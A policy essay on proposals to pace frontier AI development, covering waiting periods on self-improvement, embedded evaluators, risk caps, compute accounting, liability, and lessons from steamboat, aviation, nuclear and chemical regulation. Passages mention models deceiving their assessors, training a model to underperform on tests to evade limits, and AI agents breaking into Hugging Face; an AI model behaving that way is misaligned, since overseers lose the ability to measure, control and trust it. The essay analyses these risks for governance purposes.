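| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access of an employee | The evaluators themselves |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors | A qualified agency, which could lengthen the wait |
| Pacing | Stop at set levels of capability until safety and security have caught up | A qualified agency |

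The main change since June is that the government could now block training and internal use as well as releases. Parekh calls the combined powers "something close to a license to train". They would also change companies' incentives more than the June plan would, because a company that rushed into a training run with weak safeguards could lose the run and the months and computing power it had already put into it.

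Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland doubts that any process can prevent disputed decisions while the science of assessing risk is so undeveloped. He supports the power anyway, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

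### The waiting period and Anthropic's 14 days

The fourth and newest principle is a waiting period, which Amodei proposes should last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for minor research chores for years, so a ban on all such use would be hard to define. A waiting period avoids having to decide which chores are harmless.

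A company keeps its lead under the wait, but the lead compounds more slowly. A developer that finishes a model a month before its rivals can still start using it a month before them. The slowing effect grows as progress speeds up. If a company needs six months to build a new generation, a 90-day wait leaves three months in which the newest model can help. If it needs only two months, the newest model cannot help build its immediate successor.

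Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version for itself. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use older models for this. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that safety and security work is exempt, and that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

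Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until it improves the filters that detect misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain:

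| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide ranges. The figure for the longer wait assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. The six-week training delay gains only two or three days in the same model, because research continues while the training run is on hold. The delay may be worth more than that, because it was also meant for securing and aligning the next AI model.

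Amodei is willing to make his own company wait between a sixth and a quarter as long as he wants the law to require of everyone. That fits the race models, in which a company accepts much more restraint under a common rule than alone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects this as an excuse. He calculates that even if six more generations remain before AI escapes control, the company's waits would add only 84 days. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. His moral argument is hard to answer if you share his view of the danger. But a rival could overtake a company that waited 90 days alone, and the public would then gain much less than 90 days.

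The plan assumes, as Amodei writes, that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks] very small". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that good safeguards for today's systems do not show that careful work will be enough for far more capable ones. He also thinks Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence by trying to lead a race to the top, while its best practices remain "woefully inadequate".

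In his essay, Amodei admits that Anthropic's lead speeds up the field, but says the company has often given up revenue or much of that lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. A law would make this dispute less important because the public would no longer have to rely on one company's judgment, but it would not settle whether a few months' delay is enough.

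### Evaluators inside the company

A waiting period achieves little if nobody outside the company can see what its newest model is doing, and embedded evaluators are meant to provide that view. In September, Amodei gave them three tasks: verifying that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of finished models and the processes that train them. METR began this kind of work at Anthropic in the autumn, and in November it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

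The AI Futures Project distinguishes several degrees of access that an outsider could have to a company. Someone who may only submit questions and run tests depends on the company's honesty. Someone with an employee's login can check the company's answers against internal documents and records. Someone who works on the premises also hears what staff are worried about, and someone who can measure traffic in the data center can check whether the company's records are complete.

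Evaluators reduce the gain from hurrying by revealing it sooner, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can determine whether companies keep to a slower pace. Evaluators have no power to fine a company or stop a training run, so the effect of their reports depends on who reads them. A board may ignore the reports, but an agency with the power to block training could act on them.

Amodei uses bank examiners as a precedent. Federal examiners work full-time inside the largest American banks, and the law gives them access to any records they ask for. Their regulator can also order a bank to make changes. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing $1.95 trillion in assets until it fixed its internal controls, and kept the limit in place until 2025. Amodei's fifth principle would treat an AI company in much the same way.

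Examiners can become too close to the banks they supervise. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why it had not foreseen the financial crisis. He found a culture of deference to the banks, and one employee told him that the capture of examiners set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings before she was fired in 2012. She said she lost her job for refusing to soften a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But the recordings, which journalists published in 2014, showed colleagues reluctant to confront the bank.

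Inspection can also fail for reasons other than closeness. About 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, but none were stationed in the investment unit that lost more than $6 billion that year. Supervisors had found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its staff had not pressed hard enough for changes. An AI evaluator could similarly watch the wrong project, or report problems accurately without getting them fixed.

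Bank regulators rotate lead examiners every few years, and federal law makes senior examiners wait a year after leaving before they can work for a bank they supervised. Both rules would be harder to apply in AI, because few people can judge a frontier developer's safeguards, and many of them have friends at the leading companies or would like to work there. An evaluator who moved to a rival could also take valuable secrets along. The AI Futures Project suggests letting AI systems do part of the auditing, since an auditor can erase the systems' memory afterwards.

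### A limit on risk

The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a cap on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would cause a catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a limit such as 1% a month. Assessors have to look ahead because nobody can learn from an irreversible disaster.

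Even this limit would allow a very high risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 42%. The Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is nearly 14,000 times that rate, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash.

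A risk cap is attractive because a company could earn the right to move faster by becoming safer. It might choose a less efficient training method that makes the model's reasoning easier to follow, or plan in advance for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected. A limit on computing power doesn't give it this incentive. According to Parekh, this is why Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power.

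Both approaches rely on safety cases. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, so they might officially approve a dangerous model. Complicated judgments also make it easier to favor one company over another. Westover adds that a regulator who checks only whether a model is safe to deploy may act too late, and may overlook the risk that someone will steal the methods behind it.

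His objections are strongest for loss of control, because a model that would deceive its makers may also deceive its assessors. Assessors have better methods for testing whether a model can find software flaws or help a novice make a weapon. A law could therefore reasonably begin with thresholds for those abilities and a cruder limit on speed, and rely on overall estimates of risk only after different assessors had shown that they reach similar answers. In August, the AI Futures Project similarly placed the risk cap last among its four options because it needs the most preparation.

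### Liability and insurance

Liability sets no limits in advance, but a company that would have to pay for accidents has a reason to slow down when haste makes them more likely. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and says that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, calling liability vital but insufficient on its own.

Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage could exceed what a company owns, because the company cannot pay more than that. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is considering a shortcut with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It would gain from the shortcut if it earned $10 billion by taking it. A company close to bankruptcy has even less to lose. And if the disaster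 were bad enough, there might be no court left to hear the case.

Compulsory insurance would make developers pay for some of the risk before any accident, because an insurer would charge a careless developer more and might insist on inspecting it. But the premium reflects only what the insurer could lose. If a policy covers $50 billion of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the premium leaves out the other $9.95 trillion. Insurers also base prices on past losses, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. Insurance therefore suits frequent, moderate harms such as data breaches better than the dangers that pacing is meant to reduce.

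The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the limit in 2024. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct could have led to an uninsurable disaster. If a break-in that cost $10 million had a one-in-10,000 chance of turning into a $10 trillion disaster, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion. The developer would then pay for near misses while it still had the money. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of the disaster, which is as hard as estimating it under a risk cap.

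### A complete halt

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed halting the most advanced AI work. In December 2025, he had called for a moratorium on new data centers, a weaker measure because companies could keep training models on the chips they have.

Under a temporary halt described by the AI Futures Project, companies would have to either use their computing power to serve outside customers or leave it idle. Auditors would confirm that the customers were real, and harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to deter cheating. A halt is easier to check than a slower pace, because any large training run would be a breach. It would also leave companies with little to gain from hurrying while it lasted.

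But the race could resume as soon as the halt ended. Companies could spend the time preparing training data and making their software more efficient, and the best-prepared company would restart with an advantage. A halt would therefore need a rule for how fast companies may restart. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. But he also expects frightened politicians to choose blunt measures, such as closing a laboratory or two, if nobody has worked out a better method by the time they want to act.

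Amodei still rejects a pause. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

### What would a speed limit count?

Road police can measure speed directly, but AI capability has no natural unit. A law would have to count something that stands in for it:

| What the law counts | How a company could evade the limit | What an inspector would need to see |
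|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for research | Label research as customer service or safety work, or buy training data that another company's AI generated | Records of every large job, contracts with suppliers, and measurements from the data center |
| Research staff | Replace people with AI agents | Records of how the company uses its own models |
| Gains on benchmarks | Train a model to underperform on the tests | Unreleased models, private tests and training records |
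| Time between models | Make many small improvements and call none of them a new model | The full history of every model's training |

Staff numbers are the weakest measure, because AI already does much of the work. Benchmark gains track capability most closely, but a company learns how capable a model is only after training it, so an inspector might discover a breach too late to prevent it. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and searching the company's records for evidence of it.

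Computing power is easier to count in advance. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out a system of accounts for it. A company would first log every job on its chips, noting who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and whether the results fed into training. It would then convert different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In the paper's illustration, a developer uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable, 19% to serve customers and 4% for other research.

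Jobs are hard to sort, so Larsen and Dean would count any job that improves capability at all, even if it also serves safety. This strict definition makes it less useful to relabel capability work as safety work, but it might discourage safety research that also improves capability. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of self-improvement by about a year.

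A limit set as a percentage also loosens as companies buy more chips. At the growth rate Gan assumes, 15% of a developer's computing power in 18 months would be more than all the computing power it has today. Westover suggests, as one option, a fixed limit equal to 10% of the computing power companies have at the end of 2026. That would restrict growth more tightly, though better methods would still let companies do more with the same chips each year.

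Waiting periods avoid the need to count chips, but an inspector would have to establish when training ended, whether a model was significantly more capable than the last one, and whether each use of it counted as capability research. If the rule applied only inside the company that built the model, a contractor or rival could use the released version for research immediately. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, therefore distinguish between waits that apply only inside the company and waits that also apply to outside users. They slightly prefer a limit on computing power to a waiting period but would ideally combine the two, since the limit slows research at once and a wait has more effect later.

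Leicht also recommends combining methods, because limits on computing power are easy to agree on but fairly easy to get around. A company can hide one kind of evidence more easily than several. If it reported little capability research while its models improved rapidly, an inspector would have reason to check for unreported research. A law could also penalize a breach by adding the time the company gained by cheating, plus some extra, to its next waiting period. This would take away the company's lead, whereas a fine would have to be very large to outweigh it.

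## What happened when other industries came under shared safety rules?

No frontier developer has yet had to obey a legal limit on how fast it works, and the few binding rules on AI are too new to have much of a record. Older industries have a longer one. Makers and operators of steamboats, aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works came under shared safety rules while they had reasons to save time or money, and the results varied widely.

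### Steamboats

On American rivers in the 1820s and 1830s, steamboat captains saved time by keeping the fires burning when they stopped for cargo or passengers, so that they would not have to build up steam again. This was dangerous because on most boats the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that most explosions happened at or near docks. Captains also raced one another, though it is debatable how many explosions this caused.

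In 1838, the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected twice a year. The owner paid the inspector five dollars, and the Act did not specify any test. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008), a history of early American regulation, describes the result as a "regulatory race to the bottom", in which owners could choose the most lenient inspector along a boat's route and inspectors competed for the fees.

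The Act relied mainly on punishment after an accident. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and a crew member whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years of hard labor. But juries were unwilling to convict, and prosecutors won only nine cases in the first decade. Passengers seldom sued, partly because many owners could not afford to pay damages. By 1842 insurers had stopped covering boiler explosions. Liability and insurance, which some people now propose for AI, therefore did little to make boilers safer.

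In 1852 the U.S. Congress replaced this system with salaried inspectors, supervised by nine experts appointed by the president. Inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with cold water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the limit for normal use. If a boat failed inspection, its owner had to fix the faults before trying another board of inspectors. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke a license for negligence. Many western owners had wanted engineers to be licensed. Langlois and his co-authors suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, since each owner could save money by hiring an unqualified engineer.

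By the official count, 1,571 people died on steamboats in the five years before the law and 315 in the five years after. The first number is probably too high because it came from newspapers. Langlois and colleagues use more reliable data for the western rivers, which imply that explosions killed about 900 people from 1848 to 1852 and 230 in the next five years, although travel rose by almost half.

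But boilers had been getting safer for decades, so the law does not account for all of the improvement. The economists estimate that if the earlier trend had continued, the rate of explosions per mile would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853 and 1.7 times the actual rate in 1860. They found no effect from the 1838 Act.

The Steamboat Act of 1852 had gaps. Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* reports that collisions killed 308 of the 474 people who died that year, and attributes the collisions to sailing vessels that carried no lights. The law also failed to prevent the worst disaster, the explosion of the *Sultana* in 1865, which killed more than 1,500 people according to the encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The captain had accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler because he would have lost a profitable load of returning soldiers if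 he had waited for a proper repair.

The water-pressure test for steamboat boilers is hard to copy for AI. A boiler that failed the test leaked without hurting anyone, and engineers knew how much pressure it would have to withstand in use. Nobody has a comparable margin of safety for an AI model. The change in who chose and paid the inspectors is easier to copy. Steamboat owners hired their own inspectors under the 1838 Act, just as each AI company hires its own auditor under the White House accord.

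Research also came before effective rules. In 1830 the Treasury agreed to fund experiments on boilers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. By 1836 the institute had drafted a bill with the technical provisions that Congress adopted in 1852. Langlois and colleagues think the government may have saved more lives by paying for research and spreading the results than by regulating.

### Aircraft

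After the First World War, anyone in the United States could build an aircraft or carry passengers without a federal license. Pilots bought surplus military planes cheaply and sold rides at fairs, and their crashes frightened away customers, investors and insurers. Careful manufacturers and airlines lost business over accidents they had not caused, so they asked for federal rules. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, said that aviation was the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave his department the power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents.

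The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now certifies aircraft. A manufacturer that wants to sell a new design first agrees with the FAA on which regulations apply and how it will show that it meets each one. It then supplies calculations and the results of ground and flight tests. If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate for the design. The manufacturer needs separate approval for its production system, and every aircraft needs its own certificate before it can carry passengers. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of that type or ground them all. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, including any mistakes by the FAA that contributed to them.

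In 1929, US airlines had roughly one fatal accident per million miles flown. At that rate they would now have thousands a year, but in most years since 2010 they have had none. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Jet engines, radar and better training explain much of this, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to certification rules. But those rules required every airline to fix a fault once investigators understood it, including airlines that would rather have saved the money.

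The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken such a system. In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The next year American Airlines, which had long bought only from Boeing, prepared to order hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing responded by fitting new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot, based on the reading of a single sensor.

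Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the new 737 MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required it. Boeing played down MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, and the FAA agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

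The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Regulators have long relied on manufacturers' engineers in this way. Few people have the necessary expertise, and governments often cannot match private salaries, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied other dangerous industries for lessons about offshore drilling. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. In a company survey that month, 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. Key FAA officials also did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful after its first safety assessment.

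Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. The threat of such a loss had not made the company careful enough. In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over manufacturers' employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf.

AI regulators would face the same shortage of experts, and developers are under even more time pressure than Boeing was. Updates also need scrutiny. Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to an existing design, which limited how much of the aircraft had to meet the newest standards, and AI companies update their models far more often than Boeing updates its planes. But aviation has been able to learn from its accidents, an advantage that AI may lack. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and each crash harms a limited number of people, so investigators can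 use what they learn from one crash to prevent the next. They could not do the same after a disaster that nobody can recover from.

### Nuclear power

In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and its operators at first misread what was happening. The operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not receive a warning about this, and in March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open there and part of the reactor core melted. Most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so competition for customers does not explain this failure. But each company could save money by training its staff less or postponing repairs that required a shutdown, and each had little reason to study what went wrong at other plants.

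A presidential commission told the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict government rules. In December 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About 30 years later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill described INPO's inspections. A team of about 20 inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more weeks analyzing data and writing their report.

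The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the 26 chief executives and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, but it reported serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close a plant.

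Plant owners also share the cost of serious accidents. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the NRC, thinks the industry created INPO because it suddenly understood this. He adds that it would be nearly impossible to get insurance for a plant outside INPO.

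But in 1979 an owner could be required to contribute at most $5 million per reactor, which was little compared with the plant's value. The political scientist Joseph Rees gave a more convincing explanation in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. A second meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against nuclear power and led the government to close every plant, so even the best-run company depended on the worst-run one to avoid an accident. Insurance has since given owners a larger stake in each other's safety, because the maximum contribution has risen to about $160 million per reactor.

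Pressure from other executives did not always work. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and notes that INPO had few members and that regulation limited the competition between them.

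Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s, and no American reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. The NRC also tightened its rules over this period, so INPO deserves only part of the credit. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the plants' own staff.

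Serious lapses continued. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), which often criticizes the industry, counted 14 special NRC inspections in 2010 after events that the group called near-misses.

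Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they largely share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians called for rules on the whole industry. But AI companies compete much harder. A nuclear engineer could inspect another company's plant without learning anything that would take away its customers, whereas an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic could learn how to build a better product. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need inspectors who do not work for any developer. It would also lack the support of a strong regulator, because no US agency can close an unsafe AI project as the NRC can close a nuclear plant.

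### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so a careful company got little credit for spending more on safety. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they appear in industries the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

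Canadian chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care in 1985, and the industry's main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1989. The program had six codes with more than 100 practices, on subjects such as emergency planning and waste. The codes did not specify how much pollution a company had to prevent. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

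King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with data on 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They measured pollution using the toxic emissions that companies had to report to the government, giving more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same part of the industry. Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, and improved more slowly.

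The second finding is less certain than it sounds. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, they no longer found a statistically significant difference between members and non-members. That method relies mainly on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly than non-members. It is safer to conclude that the program did not make members improve faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so an association that looked only at its own members could easily have thought the program was working.

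A code without checks can even help a careless company, because membership makes it look like the careful ones. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen". The BP oil spill commission cites a more favorable analysis, in which executives of leading companies put pressure on laggards at industry meetings. They probably did, but the effect was too small to show up in the emissions data.

Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering the years up to 2001, found that membership in the program raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but greatly reduced its accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and can kill its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbors. If the same is true of AI, voluntary codes should work better against failures that hurt the developer than against those that mainly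 hurt the public.

The association eventually accepted outside checks. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the association's reply to the research, which said that a management system had replaced the codes and outsiders would verify a new security program. By the mid-2000s, members had to have independent auditors certify the whole management system. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, in which King summarizes the research, says that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving the program.

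The evidence that certification made members cleaner or safer is much weaker than the evidence that the earlier program failed. Auditors check whether a company has a proper system for managing risks, but a company can have one and still set itself easy targets. AI safety frameworks and the audits under the White House accord have the same weakness.

### Which conditions made the difference?

The accord can be compared with the older rules on the points where they differed most:

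| Rule | How it measured safety | Who inspected | Strongest penalty in practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat act of 1838 | No set test | Anyone a judge appointed, paid by the owner | A few convictions | No detectable effect |
| Steamboat law of 1852 | Pressure test | Salaried federal inspectors | Loss of the right to carry passengers | Fewer explosions than the trend predicted |
| Aircraft certification | Detailed design rules | The FAA and manufacturers' staff | Grounding | Far fewer accidents, but two 737 MAX crashes |
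| INPO | Grades from 1 to 5 | Permanent staff and engineers from other companies | Closure by the NRC | Far fewer emergency shutdowns |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Practices adopted, not pollution | The company itself | None | Emissions fell no faster than at non-members |
| White House accord | Each company's own standards | An auditor the company hires | None | Too early to tell |

Visible accidents helped get safety rules adopted but did not ensure that the rules were good. Boiler explosions were front-page news in 1838, yet Congress passed a weak law. A shared reputation was not enough either. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. This gives companies a reason to cooperate, but also tempts each to leave the effort to the others. A company that mainly fears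 for its reputation can also spend its money on publicity instead of safety.

The more successful rules had both inspectors the company had not chosen and a penalty it could not ignore. The 737 MAX fits this pattern, because the FAA had strong penalties but depended on Boeing's employees to tell it when to use them. INPO's inspectors could come from within the industry, as long as they came from another company and the NRC could act on what they found. Four industries are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the successful rules tended to meet several at once.

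Compared with these industries, AI is weakest on measurement. Steamboat inspectors could read a pressure gauge, and King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises because the law made every plant report its emissions. Regulators have no comparable measure of the risk of losing control of an AI model. Governments could start by requiring every developer to report the same facts about its incidents and computing use. That would at least let outsiders check whether companies that sign agreements behave better than those that do not.

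Most of these rules came after people had died or a disaster had shaken public confidence. The first major steamboat explosion happened in 1816, and an effective federal law came 36 years later. Aviation is a partial exception, because the industry had already had crashes but asked for regulation before it carried many passengers. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed the public without killing anyone, so AI regulators have had a warning that did unusually little harm.

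The rules also governed products and how companies operated them, not the speed of research. Inspectors could keep an unsafe boiler off the river without limiting how fast engineers designed more powerful ones. The FAA can delay an airliner's entry into service for years, but it doesn't limit how quickly Boeing develops the next one. The Federal Reserve's limit on Wells Fargo's growth comes closer to controlling pace, but it was a penalty for one bank's misconduct. These industries provide useful evidence about rules that require care or govern when products can be released, but almost none about whether a government can slow a whole field's research without stopping it.

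## Would shared rules protect the leading companies and hold back innovation?

Rules that make an industry safer can also protect the companies already in it. Suppose an AI safety law required audits, evaluators and paperwork that cost every developer $20 million a year. Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August. Anthropic would therefore pay about 0.03% of its revenue, while a developer with revenue of $200 million would pay 10%. The leading companies also know most about the technology, so legislators ask them what a law should contain, and they can afford more lobbyists than their challengers. A limit on how fast companies may develop AI could help the leaders even more, because a company that has to advance slowly may never catch up.

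The economist George Stigler explained how this happens in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that officials run it mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies offer politicians votes and money in return for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. The public loses, but each person loses too little to fight back. If a rule costs 200 million people $5 each a year and five companies share the proceeds equally, each company gains $200 million a year and has a strong reason to lobby for the rule.

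Stigler's theory that regulation mainly benefits the industry it regulates fits some industries better than others. American car makers, for example, fought compulsory airbags for about two decades and lost. So the question for each proposed AI rule is whether it would keep competitors out.

### Who accuses the AI companies of capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging startups. In August 2026, he objected to any agency that would approve models, calling it "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licenses. He predicted long queues for approval, which Chinese developers would not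 face.

Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. But a city that loses a few dozen restaurants still has plenty of competition, whereas an industry with five leading developers might not if it lost two.

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's September essay, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them, an arrangement he calls "a cartel by any other name". His main precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify, and twenty-five years later there were still only three. Banks shopped among these agencies for good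 grades before the 2008 financial crisis.

Gomez leaves out a few agencies that the commission approved in the meantime, but mergers left only three. The precedent is still a good warning for laws that rely on licensed AI evaluators. Congress opened the rating system to more competitors in 2006, but the same three agencies still issue the great majority of ratings. A law on AI evaluators should therefore include public entry criteria from the start.

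Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also expects companies to gain influence over embedded evaluators through pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff will eventually apply for a job there. If investors in Anthropic raise evaluators' pay to match, the evaluators will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares them to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's misleading accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

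Karpf and Sacks make similar accusations, but Karpf wants the government to enforce rules that the industry has not shaped, while Sacks wants fewer rules.

Defenders of open models, which anyone can download and modify, worry that safety rules will leave only closed ones. More than 200 companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter arguing that open models increase competition and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Of the five leading developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX signed it, but Anthropic did not. Two days earlier, however, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and that closed developers stood to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones.

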